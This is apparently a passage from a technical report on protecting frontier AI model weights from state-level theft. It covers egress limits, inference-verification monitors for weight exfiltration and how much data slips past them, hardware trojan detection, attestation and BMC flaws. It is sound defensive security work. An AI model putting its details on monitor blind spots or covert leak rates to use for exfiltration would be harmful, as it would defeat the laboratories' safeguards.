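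A company cannot search the records that a government can, so this vetting might well miss an agent whom a foreign intelligence service has prepared for years. Thiergart and colleagues say that laboratories may need government help, through classified contracts or new legal powers. Privacy law also limits what an employer may monitor, and the draft singles out California and Illinois as difficult.

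The standard compensates by requiring two people to authorize each operation on the weights, at least one of whom must be a SenL-5 custodian. Software can enforce this authorization rule, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. Two authorized people must also be present in a Red Zone at all times. A foreign intelligence service would then need two agents in the right jobs, or one agent working with a careless colleague.

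The access rules may be hard to follow in practice. All equipment and workstations on the SL5 network sit in Red Zones, which only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. An ordinary researcher therefore needs either the highest clearance, which the standard describes as a role for weight custodians, or a custodian to escort her all day. Repairs would also require escorts. At the failure rate Meta reported, a job on 100,000 GPUs is interrupted about 80 times a day. If one in ten interruptions needed a technician on site, custodians would have to escort eight repair visits daily. To be workable, a later version of the standard would probably need a separate rule for researchers who never handle the weights.

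### The arithmetic of an egress limit

The standard requires an egress limit, a cap on how fast data can leave, in case all of these defenses fail and an attacker gains control of machines inside the enclave. Hardware has to enforce the limit because an attacker who had taken over the management machines could change a limit set in software.

The time that a theft takes is

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ rate in bits per second.

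For the 2 TB weight file of a trillion-parameter model, the cap changes the situation completely:

| Outbound rate | Time for 2 TB to leave |
|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 160 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours |
| 16 Mbit/s | 12 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days |
| 0.1 Mbit/s | 5 years |

An attacker copying the model weights out at 100 Gbit/s would finish before anyone had read the alarm. Limiting the outbound connection to 1 Mbit/s would stretch the transfer to half a year, giving the security team time to notice, and the model may be out of date by the time the transfer finishes.

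Training can work under such a limit because it takes in far more data than it sends out. The checkpoints stay inside the enclave, and the data that has to leave is mostly logs, test scores and measures of progress. A 1 Mbit/s link can carry 10.8 GB a day. Thiergart and colleagues leave each laboratory to choose the figure, and list specific thresholds among their open questions.

A thief who accepts a rougher copy of the model, with 4 bits per number instead of 16, needs only 46 days at 1 Mbit/s. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each has its own 1 Mbit/s limit, the thief can take a tenth from each and have the full 16-bit model in under 19 days. A laboratory should therefore set one limit for all copies together, based on the smallest version worth stealing. The limit does not protect small secrets such as a 256-bit cryptographic key, which takes about a quarter of a millisecond to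 send at 1 Mbit/s.

A plain cap is a strong defense for a training cluster but a mediocre one for mass inference (running a finished model to answer requests from the public). Suppose that a service sends out a million tokens a second, at 16 bits each. Its normal traffic is then 16 Mbit/s, which could in principle carry the 2 TB file in about 12 days. The operator can't set the cap any lower without cutting off customers.

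Automated research, which the standard gives as a primary reason for SL5, falls in between. Thousands of AI researchers inside an enclave would send a steady stream of code and plans to machines outside it. That stream stays on the air-gapped SL5 network, so a thief would still have to cross a second barrier, but it uses up the enclave's allowance. The draft suggests removing the model's reasoning text before an answer leaves, or sending only a high-level plan for weaker models outside to carry out. If nine tokens in ten were reasoning, removing them would cut the data rate from 16 Mbit/s to 1.6 Mbit/s and lengthen the time from 12 days to 116.

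NIST's catalog also requires regular exfiltration tests, in which testers try to get data out. If they fail, the cap holds on the paths they tried, but there may still be a path that nobody knew about, such as a forgotten management cable. This is one reason the standard limits the amount of software and equipment inside the enclave.

### Checking the answers that leave

A service with public customers needs another way to tell whether its answers carry stolen data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the answers against what the model should have written, which a laboratory can work out almost exactly. The paper presents the method as a step from SL3 to SL4.

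A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server then draws one using pseudorandom numbers. Those numbers come from a short starting value, the seed. A second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should draw the same tokens, so an answer that a compromised server has altered will differ from the recomputed one. The system has three parts:

1. The gateway logs every prompt, answer and seed, along with the exact versions of the model and code.
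2. An isolated server picks some of these records at random and recomputes them with a trusted copy of the model.
3. Security staff investigate when the differences pass a set threshold.

Checking an answer takes less computation than producing it, because the checking server already has the whole text and can process all its tokens in one pass. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this makes checking three to five times as fast as producing the answer for short texts. The server also needs to check only a small sample. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day in messages of 2 kilobytes sends 500 million messages. If 1% of them carried stolen data, a random check of one message in 5,000 would find about a thousand of those a day.

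Rounding makes it harder to check a model's output by recomputing it. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is, which changes the sums slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference determines which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues found such uncertainty at about 2% of tokens, so a system that demanded exact matches would constantly flag honest servers. They instead estimate the likelihood that ordinary rounding produced each token and check how highly the model ranked it. If the checker would accept any of *k* tokens at a given position, a thief can send at most log₂ *k* bits there, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. Adding this up over an answer gives an upper limit on the data any attack can send without raising an alarm.

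The tests covered four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information that could leave to less than 0.5% of what could leave without it. Stealing a 1 TB model from a service with 1 TB of daily traffic would take an estimated 200-plus days instead of about one.

Rinberg and colleagues also prove a tighter limit for a thief whose accomplice outside doesn't know the seed. Under several further conditions, including a limit on the attacker's computation, the leak is at most slightly more than

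*p* × log₂ *q* bits per token,

where *p* is the share of tokens with more than one acceptable choice and *q* is the number of choices. With their rough values of 2% and 2, that is 0.02 bits. The million-token service would leak 20 kilobits a second, and 2 TB would take 25 years. They warn that this is a simplified model, because an attacker might find prompts that produce many more near-ties.

The guarantees also require a tamper-evident log, an uncompromised checking server, and an attacker who cannot predict which answers the server will check. Data must also have no other way out of the building. These are strong assumptions to make against a state, but they depend on a few small systems that a defender can isolate and inspect, unlike the thousands of servers that answer customers.

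False alarms are the bigger practical worry. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate as under 1% in their abstract but as 0.01% in their list of contributions. A 1% rate would mean up to five false flags in an honest 500-token answer, while a 0.01% rate would mean one false flag in every 20 such answers.

A follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, suggests that the problem is serious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) ran the earlier classifier on streams of 250 honest answers, and for every model it raised a false alarm on at least 98% of the streams. The classifier also missed every attack by a server that did not know the seed. The test was harsh because they counted the first "dangerous" token as an alarm, while Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens. Still, Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both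 papers, so the criticism comes partly from the original team.

Their replacement works like a running bet that the server is dishonest. The score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch above a chosen size and 0 if it doesn't. The number *q* is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets before checking the answer. On honest traffic the average factor is at most 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. It climbs if mismatches become more common than *q*. The monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch, and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200. By a standard theorem, the chance that honest traffic ever triggers the alarm is at most 1 in 200, even if the monitor runs forever. Allowing another 1 in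 200 for errors in estimating *q* brings the total to 1%.

This monitor raised no false alarms in the tests and caught every attack by a server without the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers. Servers that knew the seed were harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected every leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers but only 6% of leaks at 0.010 bits. On Qwen3-30B-A3B it detected none, even at 0.030 bits, because honest answers from that model already contain many large mismatches.

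At 0.030 bits per token, the million-token service would need about 17 years to leak 2 TB, so these misses may not matter much for the weights. But it could leak a 256-bit key in only about 8,400 tokens. Longer monitoring would help in some cases, and a monitor that checked one answer in 5,000 would still collect 250 in about ten minutes. It won't help where a leak causes no more mismatches than the monitor's estimate for honest traffic. The guarantee also lapses when the prompts, the model or the serving software change, which happens often in a commercial service. Each change might require recalibrating the monitor on trusted traffic.

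### What Anthropic says it does

The most relevant published account of egress limits in use is Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3, its security standard for more dangerous models. Anthropic describes "preliminary" controls on how fast data leaves the systems that hold its model weights, and calls them more experimental than its other measures. An employee who needs access to the weights must also log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get time-limited approval from a second person.

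In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic explains that the size of the weights makes them harder to steal, but it gives no figure for the limit. The company expects the limit to become low enough, over time, to make undetected theft very difficult. The early benefit was more modest. Engineers had to find out what data was leaving, and why, before they could set any limit, and Anthropic says this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

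These controls were designed for a lower class of attacker than SL5. The ASL-3 report excludes nation-state attackers and state-recruited insiders, and describes egress limits as a step toward air-gapped networks, which Anthropic thought might eventually be necessary. In April 2026, Anthropic began two "moonshot R&D" projects under its Frontier Safety Roadmap. On October 19, it reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and explored which systems would take longest to change for air-gapped operation. Anthropic does not claim to train its models under these conditions. Outsiders can't easily check its progress because it redacts the public roadmap, partly to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers.

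### Training across several sites

The most serious objection to the standard's design is that it may not fit how laboratories train their largest models. Training clusters for these models often fill several buildings, and a company that runs out of power at one site may want to add a second. The standard confines each weight enclave to "a single physical facility" and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Data that exceeds the egress limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

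The numbers are far apart. Suppose that two sites each hold a copy of a trillion-parameter model and combine their gradients after every step. Each site then has to send 2 TB in every 20-second step, so the link must carry

2 TB ÷ 20 s = 100 gigabytes a second, or 800 Gbit/s.

This is 800,000 times what a 1 Mbit/s limit allows. Even if the sites exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, they would need 1.6 Gbit/s, and a thief who could use that link could copy the whole model in less than three hours. Engineers could also compress the updates, but each update covers every weight in the model. Unless updates compress much better than the weights do, any link fast enough for training would also let a thief copy the model quickly.

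Moving updates between sites on physical drives avoids this problem but makes exchanges much less frequent. Thiergart and colleagues offer, as a speculative example, reinforcement learning (training a model by scoring its attempts at tasks) with one exchange of updates a day. A two-terabyte update would fit on a single drive. But at 20 seconds a step, a daily exchange would replace about 4,300 separate ones, and the sites' copies of the model would diverge between exchanges. Whether a frontier model would train well under those conditions is unknown. Couriers would also carry valuable drives on a regular schedule, so the sites would have to keep the decryption keys well away from the drives.

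A laboratory might reasonably ask to treat two distant sites as one enclave with a long internal cable. Both ends would meet every other SL5 rule, two encryptors would protect the cable, and the egress limit would apply where data leaves the pair. A thief inside would gain little from the link, because it leads only to another protected building. But the link's security would depend on the encryption. A state could tap the cable and record the traffic for years, hoping to decrypt it later, and the NSA's warning in December 2026 about AI discoveries and encryption makes the encryption harder to rely on. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any long-distance link can be safe enough against a state, and invite evidence either way.

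Several buildings on one guarded campus are an easier case. The draft standard already describes hardened, alarmed conduits for cables that carry an enclave's traffic between buildings, which a company can install over a few hundred meters but not across a continent. However, the draft does not specify whether a campus counts as a single facility. If it does, one enclave could cover a site of a gigawatt or more; otherwise, the largest SL5 training run is limited to what fits in one building. A laboratory that expects to need SL5 by 2028 has to know which applies before it chooses land and signs a power contract.

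## Inspecting hardware before it is installed

A laboratory that buys a tampered network card installs it inside the weight enclave, past the guards and the air gap. RAND's experts estimated that state attackers have a better than 80% chance of compromising equipment or services that an average technology company uses. Guo and Tomlinson write that intense demand for AI hardware has shortened development cycles and created a concentrated, poorly secured supply chain.

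### From chip design to the rack

Tampering takes four main forms, which need different tests. Counterfeits are parts sold under a false description, such as a recycled chip sold as new, usually for profit rather than access. Added components are extra parts on a board. *PDNPulse* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of a hidden microcontroller and a resistor placed on a power line so that an attacker can measure a chip's power use and work out its secret keys. Altered firmware leaves the hardware unchanged, so inspection under a microscope can't detect it, and operators have to check the code itself after installation. Hardware trojans are malicious changes to the circuits inside a chip, often designed to stay dormant until a rare input triggers them.

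An attacker's options depend on where in the supply chain he works:

| Stage | What he could change | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The logic, including a hidden trigger | Reviewers of the design |
| Fabrication | The layout, or the masks that print it on silicon | Someone who images the finished chip |
| Chip testing | The results, so that altered chips pass | The designer, by retesting |
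| Loading of keys and firmware | The firmware; he could also copy the keys | Firmware checks on site, though these don't reveal a copied key |
| Board assembly | Components added, removed or swapped | A buyer with a genuine board or the design files |
| Shipping and repair | The same, but for one chosen customer | Staff who check seals and retest the board |

A NIST white paper by Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), compares how dangerous different groups of insiders are when they work together. It rates trojans inserted by a conspiracy of designer, integrator (who combines the company's own design blocks with purchased ones) and manufacturer at a severity of 10. The severity drops to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. These scores are only a ranking. Designers rank highest because they know which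 input combinations are rare enough to serve as a trigger. Rekhi and colleagues also consider testing critical, since a corrupt tester can let everyone else's trojans through.

### Checking a board

The simplest check is to photograph a board and compare it with one known to be genuine. X-rays extend the comparison to hidden layers and the undersides of components. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) describes software that analyzes such images automatically. But a cloned board can have the wrong parts even if its layout is correct, and Zhu and colleagues note that clones can be hard to tell from genuine boards by eye.

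Zhu and colleagues' own method, PDNPulse, uses electrical measurements. Components on a board draw power through a shared copper network, so adding or replacing one changes the network's impedance (its opposition to alternating current) at some frequencies. The inspector touches probes to several points and measures the impedance over a range of frequencies. The board fails if its curve differs from those of genuine boards by more than the genuine boards' curves differ from one another. Zhu and colleagues tested this on seven commercial boards with seven kinds of anomaly. They report detecting an added capacitance of 1.8 femtofarads, about a tenth of what one of the smallest chip packages adds by its presence alone.

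The method takes some work because voltage regulators divide a board into separate power domains, and full coverage means measuring all of them. A BeagleBone, a small single-board computer, has 17. A failed test doesn't prove malice, because manufacturers sometimes switch to equivalent parts from another supplier. The method also isn't designed to find trojans inside chips, or a device that the attacker removes before the test.

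The method also needs genuine boards for comparison, which a buyer may have to get from the manufacturer being checked. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) avoids this by calculating the expected electrical signature from the design files. This works if the inspector knows roughly how much unintended impedance each component adds. A laboratory that plans to use this approach should ask for the design files in the purchase contract, since vendors have little reason to provide them later.

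### Looking inside a chip

Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a modified digital camera can photograph some chips through the back while they are still on the board. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes this method, which does not damage the chip but shows only features about a micron across or larger. The images could reveal the wrong chip in the right package, but not a change to a few logic gates.

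Electrical tests can compare a chip's behavior and power use with those of a trusted sample. They are cheap enough to run routinely, but a trojan with a rare trigger may do nothing during the test. Designers can add circuits that detect tampering, but a manufacturer can alter those circuits too, as *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) points out.

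Inspectors generally have to destroy a chip to see its individual gates. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) is the best public test of this approach. Moos had designed four chips and had them manufactured in four generations of technology, from 90 to 28 nanometers (smaller is newer). He could not put trojans into finished chips, so he edited the design files, which produced the same kind of mismatch between chip and file. He made ten changes to each chip's file. In four places, the chip had a logic cell (a small block that performs one operation) where the file showed only filler, and in six, the chip had a different type of cell from the one in the file.

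The other team did not know where the changes were. They milled and etched away the back of each chip, took thousands of pictures of the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope, and aligned them with the design file. Software then compared each cell with a reference image of its type. It found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris caused some of the false alarms. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, one speck can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip.

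*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) later reanalyzed the same pictures. Its software uses only the vias, vertical connections that show up as bright dots. It combines up to 50 examples of each cell type into a clean pattern of dots, then flags any cell that fits another type's pattern better than its own.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
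| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Microscope time | 34 h | 23 h | 53 h | 36 h |
| Added cells found, Puschner and colleagues | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found, Puschner and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Replaced cells found, Dorschel and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
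| False alarms | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The new software caught every replaced cell, including the three that the original team had missed. It raised many false alarms at 65 nm, where bright flaws in the images look like vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

More worryingly, some cells with opposite functions have identical dot patterns. The 28 nm chip has five such pairs, and the 90 and 40 nm chips have one each. Sharper pictures of the same kind would not distinguish them. Imaging that shows how the silicon was chemically treated might, but imaging a whole chip this way would be expensive.

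Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of Ibex, a small processor core, to show what an attacker could do with such pairs. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version made the core treat every program as having full privileges, so any program could read protected keys. They did not manufacture the altered core. The trojan is always on, so it would be exposed as soon as an ordinary program tried to use protected memory, and a version with a hidden trigger would need many more swaps. Still, the trojan adds no hardware, which weakens Rekhi and colleagues' argument that manufacturers are easier to catch because they have to add some.

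Chip designers can remedy this by telling their design software not to use the nine cell types that make up the five pairs. On the 28 nm processor, this increased area by only 0.013% and power by 0.022%. A manufacturer could still insert one of the banned cells, but the design would contain no lookalike for it to replace. Laboratories that design their own accelerators can adopt this rule themselves, but those that buy GPUs have to ask the vendor to adopt it.

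The 28 nm images covered just under one square millimeter and took 36 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need more than three years to image an 800 mm² chip, about the size of a large GPU. Faster, specialized microscopes exist, but current accelerators have much finer features than 28 nm, and Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink. The comparison would also miss a trojan that the designer put in the design file, because the chip would match the file.

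### How many boards to inspect

A cluster with 100,000 GPUs and one network card per GPU has 100,000 cards to worry about. Suppose an attacker has altered ten of them. If the laboratory inspects a random fraction *f* of the cards and never misses an altered one, its chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − *f*)¹⁰.

The same formula with 1,000 in place of 10 covers a bad batch in which one card in a hundred is altered.

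| Cards inspected | Chance of a find if 10 are altered | If 1,000 are altered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 26,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Random inspection therefore works well against counterfeits, which tend to arrive in quantity, but poorly against a targeted implant. A test that catches half of the altered cards it examines would need about 52,000 inspections for a 95% chance of finding one. Random inspection is even less effective for chips, because the most revealing tests destroy them. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) notes that a manufacturer can use a separate mask to put a trojan into only part of a batch, so destroying a few chips cannot clear the rest.

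The encryptors, the hardware that enforces the egress limit and the machines that sign code are few enough that the laboratory can inspect every one, at least with methods that leave them intact. The laboratory can also assign interchangeable parts to positions at random after they arrive. If 50 of the 100,000 cards go into sensitive positions this way, the chance that they include any of the ten altered cards is only about 0.5%. An attacker who wants an altered card in a particular position would then have to alter far more cards, which makes random inspection more likely to find one.

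Even so, a laboratory can't assume that the remaining cards are clean. If ten cards have been altered, there is still about a 90% chance that 1,000 inspections will find none of them. The laboratory therefore has to contain a targeted implant at run time, by designing the cluster to limit the damage one altered card can do. The air gap and egress limit help, because a card that has copied the weights still has to get them out. They do much less against an implant meant to corrupt training or shut down a server.

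### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the Chinese military had hidden tiny chips on server motherboards from Supermicro, a Californian company, during manufacturing in China. The reported targets included US military and intelligence agencies and Apple (Meyer, 2018, *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*).

Supermicro, Apple and Amazon called for a retraction. *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (Schneier, 2018) noted that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also denied the story. Schneier, a security expert, found such an attack plausible but didn't think this one was real. He argued that if someone had put malicious chips on motherboards in bulk, a photograph of one would already have appeared, and that there are easier and less obvious ways to plant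 a backdoor. In December, Supermicro (2018) told customers that an outside firm had tested a representative sample of its motherboards, including the type shown in the article, and found no malicious hardware. *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (Menn, 2018) identified the firm as Nardello & Co.

Bloomberg stood by its reporting and in February 2021 published a longer story, which said the first article had "captured only part of a larger chain of events" (quoted in Tsai, 2021, *The Long Hack*). According to Data Center Dynamics, the new story alleged that in 2010 the Defense Department found thousands of its servers sending network data to China because of hidden chips, and it quoted technology employees who said the FBI had briefed them. Supermicro (2021) called the story inaccurate and quoted the National Security Agency as saying it "cannot confirm" the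 incident. Hackett (2021) was also unconvinced in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*.

Supermicro's test is reasonable evidence against widespread tampering, though the company paid for it. It is weak evidence against a few altered boards sent to chosen customers, because a sample would probably miss them. Bloomberg's account relies heavily on what people said they had seen or heard in briefings, and a single altered board that independent engineers could examine would be far more persuasive. Some technical papers, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, cite the attack as fact, which goes beyond the public evidence. Defenders have good reason to plan for implants on boards, but this case doesn't show how common they are.

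### Suppliers, shipping and scarce chips

The SL5 standard follows NIST SP 800-161, US guidance on managing supply chain risk, for hardware purchases. The standard's *Security Architecture Overview* calls for an inventory that ranks components by how critical they are, a list of approved manufacturers, and continuing assessment of suppliers. Contracts must extend the same requirements to subcontractors. Incoming parts are physically inspected and tested for counterfeits and tampering. Most of these rules govern paperwork and access, so they make tampering harder to arrange but provide little evidence of whether a particular card has been tampered with.

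The standard also calls for several suppliers "where feasible", which improves secrecy in some arrangements and weakens it in others. Two encryptors in a row are safer if they come from different suppliers, because an attacker has to defeat both. But if half the servers come from each of two suppliers and any server can reach the weights, compromising one supplier is enough to expose them. If each supplier has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, buying from both raises the risk from 5% to almost 10%. Buying from both still protects the training run against a sudden shortage or a fault that disables every machine of one make.

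Tamper-evident shipping is meant to reveal tampering between the factory and the site. The supplier puts numbered seals on the crates and server cases, photographs them, and sends the photographs separately, so that the receiving team can check the seals against the photographs before opening anything. A state might be able to copy a printed seal, but a random pattern, such as glitter set in varnish, is harder to reproduce. Even a perfect seal can't reveal tampering that happened before the supplier applied it. Spare parts need the same treatment for as long as the cluster runs.

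Thorough inspection also takes time. At two hours per board, inspecting 26,000 boards would occupy 20 test benches around the clock for 108 days. If the cluster's hardware cost $3 billion and lost its value evenly over four years, leaving it idle for that long would cost about $220 million. A laboratory can avoid much of this loss by inspecting boards as they arrive and using those still awaiting inspection for less sensitive work.

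A shortage of GPUs often leads new data centers to accept less suitable processors with weaker isolation between users, according to a Lava Labs analysis reported in SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*. A company that has waited months for its GPUs will also be reluctant to send back a crate because one seal looks wrong. It should agree with the supplier beforehand on who pays for a replacement and how quickly it must arrive.

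## Checking firmware and identity on every machine

A network card can pass every hardware inspection and still run altered firmware. Reinstalling the operating system does not remove this firmware, because it is stored in the card's own flash memory. An operator therefore needs each machine to report what it has loaded, in a form that a compromised machine cannot easily fake.

Checking the version number that firmware reports is not enough to verify the firmware. iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in 2021, infected the management controllers of HPE servers and could wipe the servers' disks on command. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) reports that when an administrator installed an update, the malware faked the upgrade and stayed in place. The usual solution is to measure later code using code that runs earlier and that the attacker has not altered.

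### From power-on to the release of keys

The procedure, called attestation, works like this:

1. The device powers on and runs its root of trust, which usually starts from read-only memory. This code checks the signature on the next piece of code against a public key that the manufacturer fixed in the device.
2. The root of trust also computes a hash of that next piece, records it and hands over control. Each stage then does the same for the stage after it.
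3. An attestation server (the standards call it the verifier) sends the device a random number that it has never used before. The device signs the recorded hashes together with this number, using a private key that only it holds.
4. The attestation server checks the signature and the number, then compares the hashes with a list of approved values.
5. If everything matches, the server releases the keys that the machine needs for its work, such as the key that decrypts the weights. A machine that fails gets no keys.

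The random number stops an attacker from reusing a good report from an earlier check. Releasing keys only on a match prevents a machine that fails the check from handling the weights. If a failure only triggered a warning, the machine could keep handling them until somebody read the warning.

Malware that loads late in this sequence would like to erase the record of its own arrival. Servers prevent this with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip whose registers start at a fixed value and accept only one kind of change:

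new value = hash(old value ‖ hash of the next stage),

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. By the time a malicious third stage runs, the second stage has already added its hash. The malware can add more entries, but it can't subtract one, and nobody knows a practical way to find additions that lead back to the approved value.

All of this depends on the first stage, the root of trust. As Ruiloba Portilla explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (2025), a root of trust in hardware is harder to tamper with than one in firmware, but also harder to patch, so designers should keep it small and simple.

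### Secure boot and measured boot

People often confuse secure boot with measured boot, both of which happen during startup. Secure boot refuses to start code without a valid signature, while measured boot starts the code anyway and records what it was so that someone else can judge it.

Secure boot works without anyone monitoring the machine, but it accepts anything the vendor ever signed, including a three-year-old version with a well-known vulnerability. With measured boot, the operator can approve only the two or three versions it uses. However, measured boot relies on attestation, which needs a private key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts that key can forge the chip's reports. Secure boot needs no secret in the device, only a public key that nobody can overwrite, as Ruiloba Portilla points out.

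A training cluster needs both, because malicious code may do damage if it runs for even a minute before the report goes out, and because a valid signature is only weak evidence that code is safe.

### Giving every device an identity

A server's TPM covers the software that its CPUs load, starting with the Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI), the firmware that starts them and loads the operating system. It doesn't by itself cover the GPUs, network cards and drives, which run their own firmware. The BMC queries many of these parts over a management bus, and Moore notes that the only credential it checks is a part's connection to that bus. A counterfeit card can therefore send the BMC any description its maker chooses.

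The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard, closes this gap by letting one device check another's identity and firmware. The first device asks the second for its certificate, sends it a random number, and receives signed hashes of its firmware. The BMC often passes these reports on to the attestation server. If the random number came from that server, a compromised BMC can withhold a report but cannot forge it.

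Small chips may have no room for a TPM. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), another standard, gives them an identity using little more than a secret number stored in the chip and a hash function. At each stage of start-up, the chip computes

next secret = f(current secret, hash of the next stage),

where f is a one-way function, and then hides or erases the current secret. The chip derives its signing keys from these secrets. Altering one stage changes every secret after it, so altered firmware cannot sign as if it were the approved version. It cannot work back to the earlier secret either.

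Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their processors and accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started it in 2022. It measures the chip's firmware and builds the chip's identity using DICE. Anyone can read the design, which is an advantage over the roots of trust in most chips, whose designs are secret. A buyer still has to trust that the factory made what the design specifies.

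An operator can record each device's certificate on delivery and compare it with the supplier's list. If someone later swaps a card during a repair, the replacement fails the check, even if it is a genuine card of the same model. The check is weaker against an attacker who copied the card's private key at the factory, or who keeps the original card running elsewhere and forwards the server's requests to it. An isolated management network makes such forwarding difficult.

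### The BMC as a way in

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is the best component for judging how well these checks work, because it can change almost everything else in the server and researchers have studied it closely. It also starts before the main processors and keeps running when they are off.

NVIDIA's security researchers attacked a widely used BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI) and presented the work in August 2023 (DEF CON, *Breaking BMC*, 2023). Without the source code, they found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. The firmware encrypted its stored passwords but kept the keys next to them. It also lacked memory-attack protections that have been normal in other software for years. From the BMC, the team got into the server's operating system without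 a password and confirmed that they could turn off UEFI Secure Boot by writing to the server's flash memory. Measured boot would help here because a TPM normally records whether Secure Boot is on. AMI patched the flaws and coordinated fixes with the other companies that use its firmware.

A later, more serious flaw in the same product family, CVE-2024-54085 (CVE numbers identify publicly known vulnerabilities), let a remote attacker pass as the BMC's own server and gain full administrator access without a password. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says attackers could use that access to install malware, rewrite firmware, reboot servers endlessly or destroy hardware by raising its voltage. Eclypsium, which found the flaw, sells firmware protection products and so has a reason to stress the danger, but Moore also lists the severity as 10 out of 10.

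The flaw became public on March 11, 2025, and affected MegaRAC versions 12 before 12.7 and 13 before 13.5, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). On June 25, citing evidence of active exploitation, CISA (2025) made it the first BMC flaw in its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. US federal agencies had until July 16 to fix it or stop using the product, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. CISA did not name the attackers or victims in its notice, so there is no public basis for saying that anyone used the flaw against a training cluster.

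#### Three attempts at one fix

Supermicro's 2025 flaws were in the signature check, which should let a BMC install an update only if the vendor signed it. Supermicro's update files included a list of the parts that the signature covered, and the BMC relied on that list without verifying that it was genuine. An attacker with administrator access could therefore install altered firmware that passed the check.

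Supermicro released a patch in January 2025, but researchers at Binarly, a firmware security company, got around it and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products (Ivanov, 2025, *Broken Trust*). Supermicro patched both problems, and Binarly got around those patches too. On one motherboard, the researchers' altered code ran even with the root-of-trust feature switched on. Only the third round of patches, in January 2026, held up when Ivanov (2026) examined it in *Have you patched?*. He still had reservations, because Supermicro had kept the same signing keys and, on one model, had put the new checks in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker who already controlled the BMC might bypass them.

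The two flaws from September 2025 have severity scores of only 6.6 and 6.4 (The Hacker News, 2025), and CISA knew of no exploitation of one of them that month (GCVE, 2025). The scores are low partly because an attacker must first be an administrator, but that is a weaker barrier than it sounds.

In 2026 the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs that answered from the public internet, as described in Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). About two-thirds gave out data derived from a password before anyone had logged in, which lets an attacker test guesses on his own computers without triggering an alarm. The cause is IPMI, an old management protocol, and no patch can remove it while the protocol stays in use. Supermicro's factory passwords consist of ten random capital letters, so there are

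26¹⁰ ≈ 141 trillion

possibilities, which eight GPUs could work through in about an hour. Lava recovered the passwords of two current Supermicro boards at a US company that rents out GPUs. (The company's rules allowed the test. Lava reported the result the same day, and the company then closed the hole.) Sixteen random letters would have kept the same eight GPUs busy for about 35,000 years.

#### What has come since

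In August 2026, Moore presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in management controllers and similar devices. He estimated that the share of devices an attacker could take over without credentials had risen from 2% to 23% on the public internet, and from 8% to 29% on the corporate networks in his sample. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, which covers another of his talks, gives slightly different shares and describes the flaws as largely unpatched at the time. The research took a month and used 38 billion language model tokens, and an intelligence service can pay for many times that amount.

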